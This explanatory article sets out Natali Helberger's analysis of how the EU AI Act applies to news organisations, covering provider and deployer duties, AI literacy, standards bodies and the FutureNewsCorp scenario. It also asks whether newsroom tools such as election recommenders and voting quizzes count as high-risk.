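# Natali Helberger on the EU AI Act, the news media and the FutureNewsCorp scenario

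## What does the AI Act require of a news organisation?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages, the last in 2028. It imposes duties on anyone who builds AI or uses it professionally, and news organisations now do both. They use AI to summarise, reformat, read aloud and sometimes write articles, and some offer readers a chatbot.

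Natali Helberger, Distinguished University Professor of Law and Digital Technology at the University of Amsterdam, has followed what the AI Act means for journalism since it was a draft. She co-founded the AI, Media & Democracy Lab, which brings researchers and media organisations together. According to *Natali Helberger*, a speaker profile from the data protection conference CPDP, she also directs AlgoSoc, a research programme on public values in the algorithmic society that involves five Dutch universities and more than 75 researchers.

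### Helberger's texts on the Act

Helberger's first text on the subject was *The European AI Act and How It Matters for Research into AI*, a commentary written with the journalism scholar Nicholas Diakopoulos. It appeared online in 2022 and in the journal *Digital Journalism* in October 2023. Helberger and Diakopoulos described the European Commission's draft of April 2021 as one of the first attempts anywhere to turn the many ethical guidelines on AI into binding standards. They expected it to shape debate about responsible AI, as the EU's data protection law had done before it. The commentary addressed media scholars, whom they wanted to inform the new rules and later study their consequences.

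The spread of general-purpose AI later led lawmakers to add a new set of rules, according to AlgoSoc's *The AI Act and its implications for the media sector* (2024), and negotiators reached political agreement only on 8 December 2023. Helberger's next major text, "FutureNewsCorp, or How the AI Act Changed the Future of News", came out in April 2024. Written by her alone, it follows a fictional media company and examines whether the law could shift editorial power to technology firms.

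Helberger's fullest guide to the law for newsrooms is *Relevance of the AI Act and the Council of Europe Convention* (Helberger, 2024), an expert opinion for Switzerland's Federal Media Commission dated 30 September 2024. *AI-generated journalism* (Piasecki, Morosoli and colleagues, 2024), an article on labels that she co-wrote, appeared a day later. It examines whether the Act's transparency rules give news readers what they hope for. On 19 November 2025 she submitted research on that question to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that helps to enforce the Act, in *Written input for the AI Office Working Group 2* (Helberger, Miotto and Cools, 2025).

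### Levels of risk

The Act sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do. Article 5 bans some, such as manipulating people into significantly harmful decisions. High-risk systems are allowed but carry the strictest duties. Annex III, which the Commission can extend, lists most categories of these systems. Article 50 requires transparency for a lower tier of uses, where the main danger is that people mistake AI for a human being or synthetic content for the real thing. All other uses carry very few duties. Separate rules apply to general-purpose AI models such as GPT or Gemini, whatever they are later used for.

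Apart from systems intended to influence elections, Annex III contains no media uses, so Helberger concluded in 2024 that the Act treats AI in the media as minimal or no risk and leaves it largely unregulated. She added that the Act is a measure of maximum harmonisation, so member states have little room to pass stricter AI rules of their own for the press. That leaves self-regulation through codes of conduct, which the AI Office and the member states are supposed to encourage.

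The Act's bans apply to newsrooms only rarely. One covers software that uses biometric data, such as faces, to infer a person's race, religion or political opinions. A publisher that automatically tags its photo archive could come close to doing this. The ban has an exception for labelling lawfully acquired sets of images, but Helberger found it unclear whether the exception covers media archives or only helps the police.

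### Provider or deployer

A company's obligations also depend on its role. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, for money or for free. A company also counts as a provider if it puts such an AI system, but not a model, into service under its own name, even if only for its own use. A newspaper can therefore be the provider of a tool used only in its newsroom. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority for professional purposes.

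The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), issued on 20 July 2026, give more detail. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but national regulators will presumably start from them. On the Commission's reading, a company has authority over a system if it decides for what purposes and how to use it, even if it does not control the technology. Journalists who work under their employer's instructions are not deployers themselves, and a publisher remains the deployer when freelancers operate the system on its behalf. If a reporter pastes an interview into a private chatbot account without telling anyone, the newspaper has not decided to use that tool, and the guidelines' examples do not make clear who the deployer is.

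### One newspaper, three ways of using AI

Suppose a regional newspaper buys a summariser from a vendor to write the short versions of articles on its home page. Under the Act, the newspaper is a deployer. The European Commission gives nearly the same example, a media outlet whose editors use AI to support their written coverage of current events. The vendor must make sure that software can recognise the output as AI-generated. The newspaper must support its staff's AI literacy and tell readers when AI has generated or manipulated text on matters of public interest, unless the editorial exception to this disclosure duty in Article 50(4) applies. Apart from its bans, the Act requires little else of the newspaper.

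The Act also gives the newspaper little in return. Providers of general-purpose AI models must keep technical documentation, which the AI Office, national authorities and companies that build systems on the model can request. A newspaper that only buys a finished product cannot. Helberger warned that a newspaper also cannot assume that a model which complies with the Act was trained on lawful and trustworthy data or tested for harm to the public. The Act requires risk testing only for models with "systemic risk". The largest commercial models are the most likely to fall into that class, so her warning matters most for small models.

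Now suppose the newspaper builds a chatbot that answers readers' questions about local politics, and runs it on another firm's model. Germany's *Bild* and the Dutch site NU.nl have both offered readers chatbots. The firm that trained the model remains the model's provider, but the newspaper is now the provider of an AI system, because it has developed the chatbot and offers it under its own name. It must design the chatbot so that readers know they are dealing with AI, at the latest when they first use it, unless that is obvious. It must also mark the chatbot's output in machine-readable form, as the vendor had to do for the summariser. Because the newspaper also runs the chatbot, it can be a deployer too, and may have to make the disclosure to readers under Article 50(4). As a provider, it gains access to the model's documentation, which Helberger thought could support a first assessment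 of a model's reliability, provided that the information is detailed enough and someone at the newspaper can judge it.

According to the European Commission, a company that modifies another firm's generative system, for instance by training it on new data, and then puts it into service under its own name becomes the provider of a new system. So if our newspaper retrains the summariser on its own archive and gives it a house name, it takes on the provider's duties, even if its editors still regard the summariser as bought-in software.

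Finally, if the newspaper trains its own model, the rules for general-purpose AI models may apply, depending on what the model can do. The Act's definition, in the current text compiled in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. A model that only sorts articles by topic would fall outside it. The duties also apply only if the provider places the model on the market, so a publisher that keeps its model for internal work could argue that they do not apply. That argument is much weaker once the model powers a public chatbot.

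If the rules do apply, the newspaper has three main tasks:

- It must write technical documentation of the model, including how it trained and tested it, and keep this up to date. Open-source models are exempt.
- It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including the opt-outs with which right holders can keep their work out of commercial text and data mining.
- It must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, on a template from the AI Office.

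Helberger called this a very lightweight regime. Heavier duties, including continuous risk monitoring and cybersecurity, apply only to models that pose a systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities needed to pose such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Any model a regional newspaper trains will use far fewer.

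Few publishers will train a model. Bouché, Helberger and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as media technology*, knew of only one news organisation, the financial news company Bloomberg, that had developed a large language model from scratch. In the Netherlands and Sweden, media organisations have instead worked with the developers of national models. So for most of the press, the copyright policy and the training summary are duties that other companies owe. A publisher that suspects a technology firm of training on its articles can look for evidence in the firm's summary.

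The choice between these set-ups also affects who supervises the newspaper. National authorities normally supervise deployers, as well as providers that build on someone else's model. When the same company or corporate group has developed both the model and the system, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, is solely responsible for supervision, with some exceptions. The Commission could therefore supervise a newspaper that has its own model and its own chatbot. Bouché and colleagues had already raised the concentration of enforcement powers over models in the Commission as a concern for press freedom.

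### Staff AI literacy after the Digital Omnibus

Article 4's duty on AI literacy applies in all three cases, whatever the level of risk. Its original wording obliged providers and deployers to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff and others who operate AI on their behalf. Helberger read this broadly to mean that media staff would have to understand how AI works and what it means for their professional values and their audience's rights, and that firms selling AI to newsrooms would need some knowledge of journalism.

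That reading now needs an update, because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The lawmakers argued that a strict duty did not suit every company and burdened smaller ones in particular. The Commission must also publish practical examples of how to comply.

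Older evidence from newsrooms supports arguments both for and against this change. In a survey that the University of Amsterdam conducted with the Associated Press, published in 2024, one in five respondents said they needed training to use generative AI more responsibly. One respondent objected that "time spent on training is time not spent on journalism", and that a small organisation could not afford it. AI use was already widespread by then. In a 2023 global survey that Helberger cited, more than 75% of respondents used AI somewhere in their news work and 85% had experimented with generative AI. By December 2025, Bouché and colleagues saw several newsrooms moving from experiments to large-scale deployment.

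The legal difference between the two versions of Article 4 is smaller than it first appears, because "to their best extent" did not require a result. But the old wording gave a regulator or works council a standard to cite. A newspaper that holds one introductory workshop would probably satisfy the new version, while under the old one somebody could have asked whether the workshop was sufficient.

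### The timetable in December 2026

The Omnibus also moved several dates. Under the original schedule in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the whole Act would have applied by August 2027.

| Date | What starts to apply | Relevance to the newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First bans; staff AI literacy | All three cases |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models | Its own model |
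| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties of Article 50 | Summariser and chatbot |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking for generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026; bans on AI-made intimate images without consent and on child sexual abuse material | A chatbot launched before August |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III systems, postponed from 2 August 2026 | Only if it provides or uses such a system |
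| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, postponed from 2 August 2027 | Very unlikely |

The European Parliament and Council said they postponed the high-risk duties mainly because of delays in appointing national authorities and in producing the technical standards that companies need in order to comply. High-risk systems on the market before the new dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

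The delay changes almost nothing for the regional newspaper. Every duty in the three cases already applies, and the extra time for marking the output of older chatbots ended on 2 December 2026. The postponed rules would apply to its journalism only if it ran a system intended to influence an election, or if the Commission added media uses to Annex III.

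## Could the AI Act shift editorial power to technology firms, as the FutureNewsCorp scenario warns?

The Act requires little of the regional newspaper, but it may still affect who decides what responsible use of AI in a newsroom means. *FutureNewsCorp, or how the AI Act changed the future of news* (Helberger, 2024) explores this through a fictional story about Europe's largest news media company in 2043. Helberger used the story to criticise the draft law, particularly the role of standards bodies and the division of responsibility between providers and professional users. The abstract outlines the story, and her 2024 expert opinion explains the legal reasoning.

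Before the journal *Computer Law & Security Review* published the paper, Helberger (2023) put it online on 18 November 2023. Negotiators agreed on the Act three weeks later, so she was criticising a text that could still change.

### What a legal scenario can show

Helberger called the paper a "legal fiction scenario". She took the idea from scenario writing, in which authors invent a possible future to start discussion about the effects of a technology or a rule. Such a story can show that an outcome is possible and that the law does not prevent it, provided every step follows from the rules and from how companies ordinarily behave. It can also reveal effects that a lawyer checking one article of the law at a time would miss, such as a change in the structure of a whole industry.

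The FutureNewsCorp scenario cannot show how likely its outcome is. Another author could start from the same draft and write a scenario in which European publishers pool their money and build their own models by 2043. Helberger's conclusion allows for this, because she argued only that a law like the planned Act "can" move the power to decide what responsible AI is from regulators and editors to technology developers and standards bodies.

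### How the power would move

The argument depends on a chain of steps:

1. The law states broad aims. Since 1985, EU product laws have often set only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards. The AI Act does the same for high-risk systems.
2. The provider assesses its own system. It decides in the first place whether the system endangers fundamental rights, and what to do about it.
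3. Standards bodies turn the aims into technical rules. CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, set up a joint committee for this in June 2021, known as JTC 21.
4. A provider that follows the resulting harmonised standard gains a "presumption of conformity". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which must show that the system does not comply. The presumption applies once the Commission has listed the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
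5. The deployer mainly follows the provider's instructions.

Suppose the Act treated news recommenders, the programs that choose which articles each reader sees, as high-risk. The provider would decide whether hiding local politics from uninterested readers endangers their freedom to receive information. If it judged the risk acceptable and documented this according to the standard, a regulator who disagreed would have to prove it wrong. By the time an editor bought the recommender, the provider would have made most of these choices.

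### Who decides when a right is at risk?

The final Act kept self-assessment. Helberger argued that it leaves a "substantive vacuum" because it assigns tasks and procedures but does not settle exactly when a fundamental right is at risk or how to measure whether a countermeasure works. Technology companies, many based outside Europe, must therefore weigh conflicting rights in context, which courts and specialised agencies usually do. She also feared that companies would reduce fundamental rights to whatever is easy to document.

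Several institutions could fill this gap. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency has a permanent seat on an advisory forum, and a board of member-state representatives is supposed to help develop common criteria. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can demand documentation and tests. Helberger replied that these rules are all procedural too. She found it curious that the Act gives no role to the European Court of Human Rights or the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation that the court belongs to.

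The EU's Court of Justice, however, treats harmonised standards as part of EU law, so it can interpret them, but only after someone has brought a case.

Under the criteria the European Commission uses to review standards, which it explained to the European Ombudsman in February 2026, a standard should avoid interpreting legal requirements and its tests should be reproducible. A committee that follows these criteria can specify how a provider must look for and record risks to free expression, but it can hardly decide what counts as such a risk, so the developer still makes that judgement.

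### Who writes the standards?

Helberger cited repeated warnings from legal scholars that the standards bodies have an industrial focus, too little expertise in fundamental rights and too little democratic accountability. In July 2025, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory made a similar complaint to the Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The group argued that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants name their clients.

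The European Commission answered with a survey from within JTC 21, in which more than half of the experts were from civil society, public authorities or academia, or were independent. This is weak evidence of balance, because the Commission holds no official statistics and the committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. An "independent" could also be a consultant with undisclosed clients. The Commission itself called industry's role "central", because the work needs technical knowledge and companies are the main users of the result.

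Still, the claim that rights expertise is missing looks too strong for JTC 21 today. EU-funded organisations for consumers, workers and small businesses take part, as do the children's rights group 5Rights and Equinet, a network of equality bodies. The consumer organisation, ANEC, has experts in every working group. Its EU operating grant averages €1.37 million a year and covers its work on standards of all kinds. None of the organisations the Commission named specialises in press freedom.

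The Commission also has some control over this private standard-setting. In February 2025 a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards and found problems, including the level of detail in the technical requirements. The Commission rejected an existing international standard on AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, because its concept of risk differed fundamentally from the Act's. It can refuse to list a finished standard in the Official Journal, and the European Parliament or a member state can object to a standard after it is listed. But the Commission says it has no power to interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements. It could replace a deficient standard with its own "common specifications", though in February 2026 it had no plans to write any.

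The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, addressed the complaint in a letter of 30 April 2026, published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026). She noted that the standards form part of EU law and may affect fundamental rights. The Court of Justice had ruled in 2024 that the public interest requires access to finished standards, but it had not decided whether it also requires access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

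According to the European Ombudsman's case record (2026), Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. She concluded that the standards undergo a meaningful review of their substance before the Commission approves them. Her announcement two days later was nonetheless headlined *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

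Her decision is evidence against the idea that regulators have handed over control. It does less to address Helberger's worry about accountability, because a publisher still cannot find out which companies' experts argued for a particular rule.

### The state of the standards in December 2026

The first standard written for the Act appeared in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a quality management framework for providers of high-risk systems, covering governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July and its listing in the Official Journal to 14 October. Since the listing, a provider that follows the standard can rely on the presumption of conformity for the duties it covers. The standard applies to all sectors and concerns how a company organises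 its work, so it does not define responsible journalism.

Standards closer to Helberger's concern are still unfinished. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft on how to assess risks, went out for comment in May 2026. So did *prEN 18229-1*, the draft on logging, meaning the records a system keeps of its own operation. Its catalogue entry gives May 2027 as the publication date, only about seven months before the high-risk duties for Annex III systems start to apply in December 2027.

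To save time, the standards bodies decided in October 2025 to skip the final vote on a draft if the public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment, ends positively. The committee then addresses the comments only in the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the measure exceptional and temporary. A press organisation could therefore object to a draft and still see it published unchanged, and providers could rely on that version once the Commission has listed it.

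The delays also show how much the Act depends on the standards bodies. Late standards were one reason for postponing the high-risk duties, so even before these bodies had finished most of the Act's technical rules, they had influenced when those duties would apply.

### How far the standards reach into a newsroom

Nearly all of this concerns high-risk systems. The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, and all of them support the high-risk rules. Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, contains almost no media uses, so those rules don't cover the newspaper's summariser and chatbot. For these tools, the scenario's mechanism largely fails for now, because a presumption of conformity with the high-risk rules has no legal effect on a tool they don't cover.

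Standards could still reach newsrooms indirectly. The Act encourages companies to apply some of the high-risk rules voluntarily, and a vendor that also sells to hospitals or employers may find it cheaper to build every product to the same standard. The Commission could also add media uses to Annex III, and the high-risk rules and their standards would then apply to those uses.

For now, private influence matters more in the rules for general-purpose models, which most newsroom tools run on. Providers of these models can commit to a code of practice that spells out their duties. Bouché and colleagues noted that the providers help draft the code, along with national authorities, scientists and civil society. The code does not carry the presumption of conformity, which the Commission describes as unique to harmonised standards. But OpenAI or Google can still help write the detailed rules for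 the models a newspaper uses, while the newspaper has no comparable role unless it joins as part of civil society.

### Rule by contract

The duty to follow a provider's instructions also covers only high-risk systems. For an ordinary newsroom tool, the vendor's terms of use impose similar duties. Helberger argued that much of the actual regulation of AI will happen through such terms, and that the Act provides no systematic check on whether they are fair.

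Helberger singled out clauses that let a provider of general-purpose AI change or end a service without warning. Publishers have experienced this kind of dependence before, and she cited Facebook's changes to its news feed as an example. If a regional newspaper builds its chatbot on another firm's model and that firm replaces the model overnight, editors may no longer be able to use their earlier tests to predict how the chatbot will answer a question about a local candidate.

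Other terms discourage or forbid collecting a model's output automatically or reverse engineering the model (probing it to find out how it works). They affect the newspaper both as a customer that wants to check a product and as a news organisation that wants to investigate a powerful company. The Act lets anyone complain to a supervisory authority about an infringement, but a one-sided contract does not in itself infringe the Act.

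This part of Helberger's argument has held up better than the part about standards, because it does not depend on the high-risk category. Its evidence is limited, though. She cites the Facebook precedent, but no case of a newsroom that lost an AI tool or had to change its journalism because of a vendor's terms. She also does not show how common the clauses are in contracts that large publishers negotiate themselves.

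### Dependence on a few firms

A few very large companies control the models and computing infrastructure that the media use, and Helberger saw this as a challenge to journalistic autonomy. A change in how one popular model summarises political news could alter the output of many newsrooms at once, without any editor having decided on it.

Helberger doubted that a law built around risks to individual rights could do much about editorial power shifting to technology firms. A reader can say that a system discriminated against them, but it is much harder to identify whose right a publisher violates when it becomes dependent on a cloud company. The EU's competition law and its Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms, may cover some of these problems, but in Helberger's view others remain unaddressed.

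The AI Act could even make the dependence worse. Only models with systemic risk must undergo risk testing, so cautious publishers have a reason to prefer them to smaller models. Helberger pointed out that this would favour the few companies behind the largest models and defeat one purpose of the lighter rules for smaller models, which was to help European competitors grow.

### Buying AI more carefully

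AlgoSoc's *The EU AI Act and its Implications for the Media Sector* (2024) summarises a spring 2024 panel at which Helberger said that the Act gives media organisations fewer duties but also fewer guarantees, so it is up to them to choose responsible AI. She wanted technical documentation to meet the media's specific information needs and proposed talks between providers of journalistic AI, the Commission and the AI Office.

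Helberger's main practical remedy is for newsrooms to choose their AI systems carefully, which protects them and creates demand for better products. Small and local publishers without a legal department will struggle to judge a contract or a model, so she pointed them to the Council of Europe's December 2023 guidelines on the responsible implementation of AI in journalism, which include help with procurement decisions. Her criticisms suggest that the regional newspaper could ask a vendor for safeguards such as notice before the model changes and permission to test it.

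Vendors may not agree to a publisher's terms. Procurement works best for buyers with alternatives and some bargaining power, and Helberger's account of dependence implies that many publishers have little of either. Joint purchasing could help, but a single local newspaper will usually have to accept the vendor's standard terms or go without the product.

### Should the media have their own AI rules?

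If buyers cannot secure fair terms, lawmakers could write rules specifically for AI in the media. In 2024, Helberger set out arguments for and against such rules without taking a side. One argument in favour is that the rules could be more concrete, because they would not have to fit every use of AI from hiring to policing. Another is that lawmakers could draw on the knowledge of media organisations and specialised regulators, which would help to fill the substantive vacuum.

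The counterargument is that the press should be free from state interference. The media have long regulated themselves, and a government that prescribes how editors may use AI gains power over journalism. At the 2024 panel, Agnes Stenbom, speaking from the industry's perspective, warned that very prescriptive transparency rules might come too close to regulating journalism. She also thought that publishers should work out good practice together rather than hide behind their limited legal duties.

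Bouché and colleagues analysed the conflict under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. Article 10 protects the press from state interference and lets it regulate itself, but it also places positive obligations on states to guarantee media pluralism. A government that does nothing while publishers become dependent on a few suppliers may therefore be failing in that duty.

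The objection about press freedom is strongest against rules that tell editors what to do, and much weaker against rules for their suppliers. A law requiring AI vendors to notify newsrooms of major changes, or to allow independent testing, would not change who makes editorial decisions. Helberger's concerns about contracts and dependence mostly call for rules for suppliers.

EU member states may not be free to pass them, since the Act limits stricter national rules on the matters it regulates, though it arguably doesn't regulate the fairness of ordinary vendor contracts. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, a separate treaty, explicitly encourages complementary rules for particular sectors. It also obliges states to protect fair access to public debate and the integrity of democratic institutions. Helberger thought a state could read this obligation broadly enough to cover the media's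 dependence on large technology companies. But the treaty's wording is vague, and a lot depends on whether governments want to use it that way.

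## Should AI in the news media count as high-risk?

National lawmakers may have little room to regulate newsroom AI, but the EU could do so by adding a media use to Annex III of the AI Act. The firms that supply the tools would then have to meet the high-risk duties.

### How a use becomes high-risk

Annex III lists specific uses in eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. A system is high-risk under it only if its intended purpose includes one of these uses. The provider sets that purpose, for example in its instructions and advertising, and must classify the system before putting it on the market. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (19 May 2026), human involvement does not change the classification, so a newspaper could not take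 a listed tool out of the category by having an editor approve its output.

A provider can exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task, unless the system profiles people. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as a person's interests.

The Commission can amend the list of high-risk uses through a delegated act, which the European Parliament or the Council can block. Article 7 of the Act lets it add or change uses only within the eight existing areas, although Helberger wrote that it may add new areas. A new use must be at least as risky as those already listed. The news media are not one of the areas, so the Commission could probably list a news recommender only by treating it as part of "democratic processes". A separate heading for the media would require Parliament and the Council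 to change the law.

### A news recommender before an election

Point 8(b) of Annex III lists a use that comes close to journalism. It covers any AI system "intended to be used" to influence an election or referendum, or how people vote. Lawmakers added it late in the negotiations, as Helberger and the communication scholar Claes de Vreese noted in *Caught between grand ambitions and small print* (2024). According to recital 62 of the Act, the aim is to protect the right to vote from undue external interference and prevent harm to democracy.

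Suppose a regional newspaper's website ranks political stories by each reader's profile in the month before a local election. A reader who often opens articles about housing sees the candidates' housing plans first. Another, who rarely reads about politics, sees hardly any election coverage. The ranking could affect how the first reader votes and whether the second votes, even if the newspaper only wanted to show people what interests them.

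The text of the Act does not make clear whether this is enough. Helberger thought the wording could cover AI-driven polls, recommenders that use profiles, and even data journalism about an election. In *Freedom of Expression*, an analysis for the digital rights group CDT Europe, Lazaro Cabrera (2024) also described the status of recommenders that suggest election content as unresolved.

The Commission's draft gives a provisional answer. A system must be directed at electoral influence, and general recommenders that also carry political stories fall outside point 8(b), even though the Commission accepts that they can influence political opinions. Media outlets fall outside it "in many cases" too, unless they belong to a party or campaign, or offer voting advice. The newspaper's ordinary recommender would therefore not be high-risk. A small change of purpose could alter that:

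| The newspaper's tool | Likely status under the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender that ranks all news by reader interest | Not high-risk | Any effect on voting is incidental |
| Recommender built only for election coverage | Unclear | The draft mentions specialised recommenders only for political advertising |
| Recommender designed to get more young readers to vote | Probably high-risk | Voting behaviour includes turnout |
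| AI quiz that matches readers with parties | High-risk | It gives personal voting recommendations |
| Quiz with fixed questions and scoring | Not high-risk | It does not count as an AI system |
| Chatbot that gives only neutral facts about the election | Not high-risk | It is not meant to influence votes |

Oddly, a newspaper that uses a recommender to bring uninterested readers to the polls probably faces the strict duties, while one that hides politics from those readers to get more clicks does not. The Commission considers a system's actual effect on voters irrelevant to its classification. This is practical, since a provider has to classify its system before launch, when it knows the purpose but not the effect. But the category can therefore miss a recommender that changes many votes by accident.

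The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) welcomed the draft but asked the Commission to include recommenders tuned to promote or suppress electoral content, which would settle the unclear case in the table. It also asked for a clearer rule on general-purpose chatbots, because the draft seems to treat them the same as dedicated voting advisers if they lack safeguards against giving voting advice. This could affect any newspaper whose chatbot answers questions about local politics. In October 2025, AlgoSoc researchers reported that one in ten Dutch citizens were likely to ask AI for election advice.

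The Commission took comments until 23 July 2026 and, according to European Partnership for Democracy, will adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year. They will not be binding, so a court could still read point 8(b) more broadly.

### The exemption for campaign tools

Point 8(b) leaves out systems whose output people are not directly exposed to, such as tools that handle a campaign's administration and logistics. The Commission's examples include software that schedules rallies or predicts which past donors will give again. This exception could not cover the newspaper's recommender, because readers see its ranking directly.

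Helberger objected that a system used in the back office is not necessarily less harmful than one that voters encounter directly. In her expert opinion, she called for a narrow reading of the exemption, a position she attributed to her work with de Vreese. Strategic uses would then remain high-risk, such as advising a party to frighten voters or spread disinformation, or setting the criteria for matching AI-generated advertisements to particular people. Voters would see only the resulting campaign, not the advice behind it. She cited a report by the Dutch news programme *Nieuwsuur* that chatbots had given this kind of advice about the 2024 European elections.

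The exemption's wording gives Helberger some support, since the tools it names are administrative and logistical, and advice on frightening voters is neither. However, the words "such as" show that these tools are only examples, and the test is whether people are directly exposed to a system's output. The Commission's draft reads the exemption more broadly, applying it to software that selects a campaign's topics and software that drafts slogans for a party to review and deliver.

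The European Partnership for Democracy proposed a position between the two, which would include the analysis of voter data when the results feed directly into activities aimed at voters, such as targeted advertising. This test looks easier to apply than Helberger's, because an authority could trace the output from the analysis to the advertisement without deciding what counts as strategy.

### What the duties would be

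Suppose a vendor sells the newspaper the turnout recommender, and the system counts as high-risk. Once the postponed duties apply in December 2027, the vendor would have to look for and reduce risks throughout the system's life, including the risk that someone uses it to discourage voting. It would also have to check the training data for bias, make the system accurate and secure, and assess whether it complies with the Act before selling it. Helberger pointed out that these duties would not require the vendor to prevent every false output, although systematic falsehoods could oblige it to act.

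The newspaper would have fewer duties than the vendor. It would have to follow the vendor's instructions, train the people who oversee the system, make sure the reader data it feeds in is relevant and representative, and tell the vendor about malfunctions and risks. If it had built the recommender itself, it would have the vendor's duties as well.

Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use such a system. Helberger concluded that media organisations would not have to, because they are not bodies governed by public law. This holds for a private newspaper but looks doubtful for some public broadcasters, such as Germany's regional stations, which are institutions under public law.

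General-purpose AI makes it harder to divide duties. Helberger and de Vreese considered a political party that uses ChatGPT in its campaign. By giving the system a new purpose, the party takes over the provider's duties, including responsibility for the quality of training data that it cannot control. OpenAI would not even have to help, because its terms prohibited use in campaigns. Helberger and de Vreese called this unfair and warned that it could widen the gap between rich and poor parties. A newspaper that turned a general-purpose model into a voting adviser could end up in the same position.

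### Proposals for a longer list

In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed listing the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms as high-risk, whether or not anyone intended to influence an election. Negotiators rejected the amendment, according to MLex's *EU’s AI Act self-employment provisions raise social media scope-creep questions*. The proposal would not have covered a newspaper's own website.

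Lazaro Cabrera doubted that high-risk status would add much for recommenders. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already requires platforms to explain their recommenders' main parameters, and the largest must offer a version that does not rely on profiling. This argument is good for Facebook or TikTok but weaker for the regional newspaper, because a site that publishes its own articles is generally not an "online platform" under that law, so its readers do not get that right to switch profiling off.

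Others wanted to list deepfakes as high-risk, and Helberger cited the legal scholar Felipe Romero Moreno and a 2021 report for the European Parliament's research service. In *Is election integrity integral to the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), European Partnership for Democracy complained that deepfakes and chatbots, often named as threats to elections, mostly fall into the category with the least protection.

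At the 2024 panel on the Act, Diakopoulos said he was struck that the media were not a higher-risk case, given generative AI's role in misinformation and its potential to disrupt democratic processes. He was thinking particularly of that year's presidential election, and he wanted regulators to anticipate risks that are not yet visible. Stenbom wanted the law to let media companies experiment without major administrative burdens, because they have to keep developing to stay relevant.

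These two positions conflict less than they seem to. Much of the misinformation that worried Diakopoulos comes from people outside newsrooms, and labelling newsroom software high-risk would not stop them. It would burden the companies Stenbom spoke for, especially small publishers. The case for listing is stronger where the newsroom's own tool creates the risk, as with an AI quiz that tells readers which party suits them. The Commission's draft already includes such quizzes.

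### Helberger's doubts about the high-risk label

Helberger wanted lawmakers to discuss whether some media uses of AI belong in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, but she has not called for the media as a whole to count as high-risk. She called the Act's classification of synthetic content as low-risk "undifferentiated and misleading", because the danger depends on the situation. A fully automated article, a fake video made to deceive, or synthetic content in an election campaign may threaten fundamental rights more than an AI-generated illustration does. She also asked for "some realism" about what the high-risk duties could achieve.

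One objection is that the duties focus too much on the AI system and too little on its surroundings. Two newspapers could buy the same recommender. At one, an editor checks before each election whether any candidate has disappeared from readers' pages, while the other has no guidelines and nobody checks. Readers of the second paper are worse off, especially if it is the only one in the region, yet the vendor's documentation could be identical. The Act does require human oversight and trained staff, but it contains no concrete obligation to consider things like missing ethical guidelines, readers' trust or the available alternatives.

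Helberger also questioned whether technical or quantitative measures can capture harm to human rights at all, in addition to the Act's lack of benchmarks. The vendor could count how many political stories each reader sees, but could not tell from that number whether a reader who sees two a week has lost part of their freedom to receive information or simply prefers sport.

Finally, many concerns about AI in the media do not fit under fundamental rights. Helberger mentioned declining trust in the media and a growing divide between publishers that can afford to invest in AI and those that cannot. She warned that if nobody has to look for such effects in advance, people may notice them only after they have caused harm.

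All three reasons concern how well the duties would work, so they don't show that media uses are harmless. They would also apply to many uses already in Annex III, such as software that selects job applicants. A supporter of listing could reply that imperfect checks are better than none. Whether media uses should be listed depends on how much the checks would cost and how much harm they would prevent, and Helberger's opinion includes no estimate of either.

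### Beyond reducing risk

Helberger's more basic objection is that a risk-based law aims to minimise harm and gives companies little incentive to do more. The newspaper could design its recommender to show readers a wider range of candidates and opinions, but the Act would not reward it for this. If the aim was to affect how people vote, the recommender could even become subject to the high-risk duties.

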